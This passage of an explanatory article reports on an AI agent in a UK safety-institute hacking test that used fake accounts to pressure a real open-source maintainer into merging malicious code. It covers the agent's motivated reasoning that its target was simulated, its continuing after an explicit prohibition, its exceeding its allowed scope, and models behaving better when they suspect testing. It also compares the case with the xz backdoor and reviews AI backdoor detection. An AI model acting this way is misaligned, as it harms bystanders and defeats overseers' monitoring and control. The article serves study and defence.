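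In an earlier case, during a different challenge, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was wrong because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this and three other incidents, all from cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built.

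To look for more incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The method isn't perfect, since an earlier, smaller search missed one of the four, but the result suggests that such behaviour is rare outside hacking tests. It is much weaker evidence of how agents behave when customers use them, because the transcripts came from Anthropic's own work.

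### How unusual were the conditions?

The agent's job in the test was to break into something. A coding agent asked to fix a crash has no comparable reason to look for a way into other people's machines. This difference probably limits the lesson for ordinary projects more than anything else about the test.

AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access. This was standard in its hacking tests at the time, but AISI has since stopped doing it. Many coding agents also need internet access for their normal work, and some have their own GitHub accounts.

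AISI tested the models with the providers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, switched off, and it stresses that nobody could buy them in that configuration. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, for defensive security work, and without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. So filters may protect these organisations less than they protect most of Anthropic's customers.

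In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave the agents instructions written for the easier version of the challenge, which put the intended route off limits. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, relays Anthropic's view that this made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. An agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to try something else. But the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the instructions were correct. Mythos 5 also tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with the faulty instructions.

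AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It had assumed that models with modern training didn't need these instructions. Most people who start a coding agent make the same assumption, and few tell it not to invent supporters for its pull requests.

Finally, the agent often stated that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, the case would be closer to a misunderstanding than to an attack. AISI called the evidence mixed in its first report and spent about the next two months testing this explanation.

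### Would it have stopped if it had known?

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI using the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for the developers, with neutral ones.

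The researchers then made up to 16 clarifications to the summary. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. Others stated outright that the developers were outside the exercise and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 samples for each of nine versions of the summary. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether the attack would hurt anyone and whether it was within the rules.

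With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out, so some samples were less serious than others.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which said that the developers were real, outside the exercise, and not to be influenced. Mythos 5 attacked anyway in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The summary still contained the old attack plan, so the model was reading contradictory notes. A real prohibition would more often come from the user or the system's standing instructions, and might well work better there. Even so, the sensible response to such a contradiction is to stop or ask, and the other 22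 samples show that the model could understand the instruction.

Like Mythos 5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. Of the seven models, only Opus 5.5 didn't. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others.

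Interviewing an agent is therefore a poor way to vet it. A project could ask an agent whether it would ever pressure a maintainer with false accounts, get a correct and sincere-sounding answer, and learn little about what the agent would do forty steps into a difficult task. Models that stopped attacking in the replays offer little reassurance either, because they typically didn't undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

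### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no, and they judged 15 kinds of reasons it gave to be clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude Code. The model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted character, but plenty of real programmers keep such a file. It also cited the maintainer's profile, which mentioned AI coding tools, in 83% of its answers, and how quickly the maintainer's own pull requests were merged in 45%.

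These habits are normal among people who program with agents, so a model can rationalize that a maintainer who adopts the tools is part of an exercise.

Other reasons were circular. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be the intended one. In 17%, it argued that a real competition would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be an outsider. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was fake, although the model was released that year.

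All of the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real; the opposite conclusion would have meant abandoning the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They concede that their evidence for the role of training is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

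Their most persuasive result comes from repeating the question after every turn of an attack. As the attack progressed, Mythos 5 more often said the maintainer was simulated, but what it learned along the way didn't justify this. In 18 of 25 runs, another model judged that the new evidence counted against a connection with the exercise. It judged that the evidence favoured a connection in only one run.

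This would make an agent harder to supervise in an ordinary project, because someone reading its reasoning for signs of bad intent might find a calm explanation of why the action was fine. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents for this reason.

A refusal in the summary of Mythos 5's reasoning was weaker evidence of deception than it first seemed. Anthropic uses a smaller model to write these summaries, and at one point in the incident the summary broke off with a refusal to assist with social engineering. The Record reports that AISI took this as support for reading the main model's reasoning as deceptive. But similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts in the later replays, depending on the model, so the summariser seems to refuse often when the subject is hacking.

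### Eight models, 100 scenarios

The replays all started from one incident. To find out how general the behaviour was, the same researchers had another AI system generate 100 different hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer. Everything was simulated in these tests too.

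| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
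| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 did so mostly because it detected an obstacle that a more capable model might get past. Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

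GPT-6 Astra's 32% is the hardest figure to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model that knows no real people are involved may behave differently from one that doesn't. But the attacks still broke the rules it was given, and Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is in a simulation. Such claims can also be wrong, as when Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated.

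These results don't show how likely an agent is to attack the next project it works on. Every scenario was a hacking challenge that had already gone badly, and the researchers say they have no evidence about other kinds of work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes frontier models sabotaging code in other settings, but those were also experimental scenarios.

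### Why did newer models do better?

AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings before both published their analyses on 23 October. They agree on most points. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that Anthropic's later models were much better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted by Constantin). AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

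Anthropic and AISI differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI says it can't tell, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the runs AISI analysed for such suspicions. The researchers read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the replays and found that these suspicions generally led it not to attack. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave worse in a repository where it thinks nobody is watching.

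Both explanations could be partly true, and the results for Mythos 5.1 give some reason to think the improvement is uneven. In the 100 scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code in one run out of 300, a fall of well over 99% from Mythos 5. But in the replays of the real incident, which began with an attack already under way, it often continued the attack. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in simulations based on Anthropic's other incidents, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

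These tests measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if training had taught the model to leave strangers alone, its results should have been good in all three. Perhaps it has learned not to start such an attack but hasn't learned to abandon one, or the 100 scenarios looked more like a test than the others did. Either way, a project shouldn't rely heavily on the 0.3% figure.

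Neither Anthropic, which made the model, nor AISI, which ran the test that went wrong, is a disinterested judge. In October AISI was giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. The value of such a review depends on its terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a different matter, was based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic has since promised METR much wider access for its own four incidents, including to staff, who may share confidential information.

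### The agent and Jia Tan

The agent's behaviour toward myNetwork looks in places like a hurried version of the xz attack.

| | Jia Tan and xz | Mythos 5 and myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A library on a great many Linux systems | A small project that the agent wrongly linked to its task |
| Cover work | Over two years of useful patches | None known, though the pull request posed as a useful update |
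| Pressure | Two accounts' complaints to a tired maintainer over two months | Comments and emails within four days |
| False supporters | Probably, though nobody has proved it | Yes, according to the agent's own logs |
| What the pressure was for | A new maintainer | One merge |
| Response to awkward questions | A supposed fix, then a quietly altered release | A claim of an honest mistake, then altered code |
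| From first contact to malicious code | Nearly 28 months | Four days at most |
| Outcome | Shipped, and discovered after just under five weeks | Refused before merging |

The biggest difference is the work done beforehand to build trust. By the time Jia Tan published a backdoored release, the account was a co-maintainer and didn't need anyone else's approval. The agent was a stranger asking for a favour, so its code had to get past whoever happened to be looking.

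This also made its pressure much easier to recognise. Kumar and Ens complained about slow progress, which was a real problem at xz, and they supported a contributor with a good record. A new account that insists on an immediate merge, backed by another new account, should make most maintainers suspicious. This wouldn't quite have matched Andres Freund's warning sign, which was pressure to give up control, but ordinary impatience from a stranger is reason enough to slow down.

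The attempt still came closer to succeeding than it should have. Demir was an outsider with no duty to check anything, and two confident replies made him wonder whether he was wrong. At Anaconda, an agent with no apparent malice wore down a maintainer with the same kind of persistence, and nobody like Demir intervened in time. Running the code somewhere safe instead of continuing to argue settled the question at myNetwork, whatever the accounts posted next, and would have worked equally well against a human attacker.

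The agent's malware was crude enough for one careful student to confirm in an isolated environment. The same approach might not have worked against xz, where part of the backdoor was never in the repository.

The run's four days also don't show how long an agent could persist. The agent had a fixed allowance of text, which it eventually used up, and the task gave it no reason to spend months building trust. Kai Gritun had already shown that an agent can supply a stream of acceptable patches. An operator who wanted to repeat the xz attack would have to combine that kind of work with the false supporters over a long period.

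### What if a person gives the order?

Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack myNetwork. AISI said in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. However, a person who wants a backdoor in a real project could tell an agent to insert it, or to do only part of the job.

Several real cases resemble an agent inserting malicious code itself, but none is an example of it. Nobody has reported anything malicious in the patches from Kai Gritun or the Fedora agent. The people behind the Nx malware did instruct agents, but only to look for secrets.

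A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that nobody is trying. Demir argued with two accounts for some time and never suspected that either was an AI. If the agent had belonged to a criminal, the public would have seen a malicious pull request from a dishonest stranger, like those people sent long before agents existed. The agent's role is public only because AISI had the logs and chose to publish. A successful backdoor would be even harder to trace to an agent.

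AISI's experiments don't measure how readily an agent would obey such an order. Most of the newer models held back because the target was out of scope or the attack would do harm. A dishonest user can remove the first reason by lying, for example by saying that the project belongs to a client who has agreed to a security exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in some runs where the model did attack, it had taken a routine message telling it to continue as the user's authorisation.

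The providers' filters would presumably stop some requests, but AISI had turned them off, so we can't tell from the incident how many. The filters should work best on obvious malware like that in the myNetwork pull request. A backdoor that could pass for an ordinary mistake would be much harder to filter out.

A careful attacker might not ask an agent to write the backdoor. In xz, the malicious commits were a tiny part of what Jia Tan contributed. An attacker could write that part by hand and use an agent for everything else, including bug fixes, translations, polite reviews and two years of prompt replies. There would be no reason for a filter or a well-behaved model to block these requests, because each would be for useful work.

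## Can AI find a planted backdoor?

If neither a filter nor a well-behaved model stops someone from writing a backdoor, the project has to find it before users install it. AI tools can read far more code than any maintainer. They have become very good at finding accidental vulnerabilities and are fairly good at recognising malicious packages, which attackers upload to registries by the thousand. That doesn't mean AI would have caught the xz backdoor, which was written to look harmless. There is less evidence about finding backdoors of that kind, and it is less encouraging.

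### Accidental vulnerabilities

At the start of 2025, models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test. In 2026 they found over 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The best public record of this work on real software comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model for finding flaws. Companies mostly keep the flaws they fix in their own products private, but Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for open-source code. These are the totals for 2 November.

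| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a new release | 629 |

The 94.2% is a good result, but it covers only the one-sixth of candidates that the firms have reviewed. It also counts real flaws that somebody had already reported and ones the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because those maintainers had asked for everything. curl's maintainers received their findings this way, and most of the ones they assessed were not vulnerabilities.

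Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In the ledger where Anthropic tracks individual findings, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between early September and early November, Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 findings, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

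Anthropic counts 629 fixed flaws, almost three times VulnCheck's 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck's includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's count is probably the better guide to how many flaws are gone. Even so, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws they had been told about.

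VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. This is a much weaker criticism than the backlog, because the purpose of finding a flaw early is to fix it before anyone exploits it.

Letting AI write the fixes doesn't yet clear the backlog. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a complete fix. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, and sometimes they changed how the program behaved. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

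Maintainers also have less time before the details of a flaw are published. Anthropic used to wait 90 days, but *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. There is a reasonable case for the change. Attackers with similar models can presumably find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users for less time. But the shorter deadlines are hard on volunteers who already have a queue of reports.

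Glasswing provides little evidence about whether AI can find planted code, because all the CVE records that Anthropic lists describe what look like mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A scanner can often prove that kind of flaw by making the program crash, since nobody wanted it to crash. A backdoor does what its author wanted, so the scanner may have to judge whether the project's developers wanted that behavior too.

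### Malicious packages

Most malicious packages are much cruder than the xz backdoor. An attacker uploads a new package, or a new version of a hijacked one, and the code steals passwords or fetches more malware soon after someone installs it. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's database gained 7,197 malware advisories in 2025, 69% more than the year before.

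Researchers tested three language models, chosen partly for their low cost, on 4,884 files from npm packages, half of them malicious. They asked the models for a verdict in two different ways. The models missed between 7% and 12% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the harmless ones. On the 512 largest files, they missed between 28% and 40%. When the researchers first processed these files with a tool they had built, the models missed between 16% and 22%, but false alarms rose to as much as 2.9%.

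All four researchers work at Socket, which sells this type of scanner, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They say language models have been invaluable in identifying packages from recent attacks such as Shai-Hulud, which reached more than 1,150 npm packages in its first wave in 2025.

A model may also do well on old malware because it read about it in training. To check for this, *MalTotal* (2026) included 260 malicious packages that came out after the two models it tested were released. The detector still performed strongly, so memory can't explain all of its success.

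In a real registry, far fewer than half of the packages are malicious. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, ran a detector on about 92,000 packages that appeared on PyPI over 37 days, of which 216 turned out to be malicious. Their detector uses an older kind of machine learning, not a language model. It scores each package, and whoever runs it sets the score that triggers an alarm.

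| Target for false alarms | Malicious packages found, of 216 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of harmless packages | 196 | 9,152 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 |

On the strictest setting, more than half of the detector's alarms were real, but it missed more than half of the malware. PyPI's maintainers would probably still prefer that setting, which would give them about two false alarms a day. They have about 20 minutes a week for this work, and they dropped an earlier malware scanner because it raised too many false alarms.

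A company can use a looser setting because it only needs to watch the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues tried this with a large software company whose dependencies had 1,596 releases in the same period. Even on the 10% setting, the detector raised only 46 false alarms, slightly more than one a day. Nobody attacked any of these packages during the trial, so the trial couldn't measure how many attacks the detector would have caught.

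Laboratory results also overstate how well detection works in practice. In an earlier run on live PyPI uploads, the detection rate fell to 69%, from about 95% on the researchers' test data. Attackers change their methods, so old malware is only a rough guide to what they will upload next.

### Planted backdoors

Three recent tests more closely resemble the xz problem. In *CyberDual* (2026), one AI agent hid an exploitable flaw in ordinary maintenance work, and a second agent reviewed the code and could edit it. Using three different reviewers, the researchers ran 1,088 attacks and checked whether each still worked after the review.

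Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli built Lily, a tool that doesn't use a language model (*Not In My Git Yard*, 2026). It runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and looks for behaviour that is both new and unusual for that program. They tried it on individual commits and whole releases.

The third test, BinaryAudit, uses compiled programs, which are what most users run. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to several open-source network programs and compiled them. They gave AI agents the compiled programs and standard tools for taking them apart, but not the source code. In most tasks, the agent had to identify the function that contained the backdoor. The BinaryAudit figures below come from Quesma's results page for the project, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, and cover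 the two models with the best balance between detection and false alarms.

| Test | What the detector examined | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberDual, Claude Sonnet 5 | Source code | 85% | – |
| CyberDual, Claude Opus 4.8 | Source code | 88% | – |
| CyberDual, GPT-6 Sol | Source code | 91% | – |
| Lily | Commits | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily | Releases | 83% | 4.3% |
| BinaryAudit, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
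| BinaryAudit, GPT-5.2 Codex | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |

The CyberDual results are the most encouraging for AI review, because there were many attacks and the reviewers were recent models. But roughly 100 to 160 working attacks still got past each reviewer, which is a good reason not to let code merge on an AI's approval alone. The catch rates also don't show how often the same reviewers would delay or rewrite honest code, which matters because a reviewer could catch every attack by rejecting everything.

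Lily raises few enough false alarms on commits to be useful, and each alarm points to fewer than a dozen lines. Its catch rate is less certain because the researchers tested it on only 13 backdoored commits, some of them synthetic. They ran it 20 times on each, which shows how consistent the tool is but doesn't make up for having so few different commits.

The BinaryAudit results are from early 2026, and models have improved so much since then that today's would probably score higher. Even so, the backdoors weren't especially subtle, and Grabowski and colleagues say a skilled human analyst could have spotted them relatively easily. Across the models in their original article, 28% of the checks on clean programs produced a false alarm. GPT-5.2 Codex's rate was 0%, but only some of the benchmark's 33 tasks use clean programs. That is far too few to show that a model's false-alarm rate is below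 0.001%, the level Grabowski and colleagues consider practical.

Finding backdoors in compiled programs matters because neither SolarWinds' customers nor FireEye had Orion's source code. AI agents could save analysts in FireEye's position a lot of work if a person checks the agents' findings, but judging by these scores, they couldn't yet replace the analysts.

### Trying the old cases again

Several researchers and companies have tested their tools on known attacks and reported that the tools detect them. CrowdStrike, which helped investigate SolarWinds, ran SUNSPOT through a machine-learning model that it had shipped to customers in September 2019. According to CrowdStrike, the model detected the file "at high confidence". The file appears to date from February 2020, so the model can't have learned from it.

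That rules out one flaw in the test, but several remain. CrowdStrike tested only one file, which its own investigators had already found to be malicious. A single file can't show the false-alarm rate, and a model that flagged half the programs on a build server would have flagged SUNSPOT too. CrowdStrike also sells the product and decides which results to publish, so it would have had little reason to write about a miss. It does warn readers not to rely on this kind of analysis alone against a sophisticated attack.

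The result also has limited relevance to SolarWinds. SUNSPOT was the tool that altered the builds, not the backdoor that customers received. Detecting it would have helped only if someone had run CrowdStrike's product on the build machines and acted on the alarm.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-5 compared a clean version of xz's compiled library with the backdoored one. The two versions differed in 79 functions. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini both ranked the relevant malicious functions among the five most suspicious. GPT-5 also correctly called the change malicious, but GPT-5 mini did not do so reliably.

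Reducing 79 functions to five would have saved an analyst a lot of time. But the test took place long after the backdoor became famous, and GPT-5's training data probably included accounts of it. The researchers also chose the right library and the right two versions to compare. In March 2024 nobody knew to compare those versions, so a distribution using this method would have had to compare every update of every package.

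Kokkonis and colleagues are more careful about drawing conclusions from past attacks. They conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, including the one on PHP's server, based on repeated trials alongside hundreds of harmless changes. They don't claim this about xz. But their collection contains only backdoors that somebody has already found or invented, so it can't show how Lily would do against an attacker who had planned for it.

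A more convincing test would finalize the detector in advance, run it on every package that arrives, and record every alarm before anyone knows which packages are malicious. Montaruli and colleagues' trial on PyPI comes close, and its results were noticeably worse than laboratory results.

### Ten malicious changes in a million

Suppose a hosting platform checks 1,000,000 pull requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 9 of the 10 but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes almost 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

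People would stop reading the alarms carefully long before the end of that year. They might well dismiss the real ones along with the false ones, just as Freund and the Fedora packagers at first mistook the xz warnings for ordinary bugs.

There are several ways to improve on this, and each has a cost.

| Approach | Malicious changes found, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
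| One check on everything | 9 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| A second, independent check on whatever the first one flags | About 8 | About 100 | 1 in 13 |
| One check on 10,000 high-risk changes that include 5 of the malicious ones | 4 or 5 | About 100 | 1 in 23 |
| One check on everything, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001% | 9 | About 10 | Almost half |

The second row assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and that their mistakes are unrelated. Under those assumptions, adding the second check misses about one more malicious change but removes 99% of the false alarms, which is usually a very good trade. But if the second checker is a related model, it may well flag the same harmless code. If it repeats half of the first model's false alarms, 5,000 will remain. Running the code in a sandbox, as the student did at myNetwork, is a more independent check than asking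 another model to read it.

A platform that scans a narrower target won't examine some malicious changes, but this can still be sensible if it chooses the target well. For xz, a distribution could have scanned only the files that were in the release archive but not in the repository. There are far fewer of these than there are commits, so a person could have read the model's reasons for each alarm.

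The last row shows why Grabowski and colleagues ask for such a low false-alarm rate. None of the backdoor tests is large enough to show that a detector achieves it. To check, a project would need to run the detector on at least several hundred thousand harmless changes.

These numbers are invented, and real ones could be better or worse. Malicious packages were much more common on PyPI, at about one in 425, than malicious pull requests are in this example, at one in 100,000, yet false alarms were still the main obstacle there. But a single project gets far fewer than a million pull requests. With 500 a year, a 1% false alarm rate means five false alarms, which most maintainers could tolerate. A project that small would probably never receive a real backdoor, though, and after a few years of false alarms its maintainers might reasonably turn the detector off.

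### Would an agent have pursued Freund's half-second?

Freund first noticed unexplained processor use and measured the half-second delay later. An agent could easily have made that measurement. It could also have run the profiler, compared versions of the library and rebuilt xz from the repository, which are routine tasks for today's models.

It's less clear that an agent would have started investigating. Freund was measuring a database's speed, and the SSH server was interfering with the measurement. An agent given that task might have stopped the server, taken a clean measurement and correctly reported success.

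Some evidence suggests that agents give up on good leads. In one BinaryAudit task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that contained the backdoor, assumed it was a normal feature of the program and moved on. Other agents spent most of their effort on harmless libraries. These were models from early 2026, and people make the same mistakes.

An agent could routinely look for the cause of every slowdown that follows an update, across thousands of packages that no engineer has time to examine. Almost all of the slowdowns would have harmless causes, but ruling them out would take computing time rather than an engineer's time. This seems to me a more promising way to use agents to find the next backdoor like the one in xz than asking them whether code looks malicious.

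Freund also remembered the odd warning from February, so an agent would have to keep notes from one investigation to the next. It would need to know, as he did, not to report the problem to xz's maintainers, because that would have alerted Jia Tan.

A fair experiment would be relatively simple. Researchers could put a harmless stand-in for a backdoor into a new version of a library so that it runs slower, ask agents to do an unrelated speed test, and count how many investigate the delay. They would also need to include ordinary slowdowns, to see how much time agents waste investigating those. The xz backdoor is no longer a suitable test case, because recent models were almost certainly trained on accounts of its discovery.

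### Has AI found one first?

Automated detectors have already found real packages that contain backdoors. Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught 92 malicious packages on its strictest setting, five of which installed a backdoor on the victim's machine. The researchers reported their finds to the Python community. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency in the Axios attack within minutes, although it may not have used a language model to do so.

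In these cases, the harmful code was in a package that existed to do harm, but the xz backdoor was in an established project that people had good reasons to trust. People were the first to discover the backdoors in xz and SolarWinds. At myNetwork, too, the student had spotted the malware before he asked Claude to help evaluate it.

This record is only weak evidence that AI can't find a planted backdoor. Very few backdoors of this kind are discovered, and when xz and SolarWinds happened, hardly anyone had a capable model reading every change. A success might also go unnoticed. In CyberDual, a reviewer could succeed by removing the flaw without recognising that someone had planted it. If that happened in a real project, its users would be safe for the moment, but the commit history would show an ordinary bug fix and the attacker would still have commit access.
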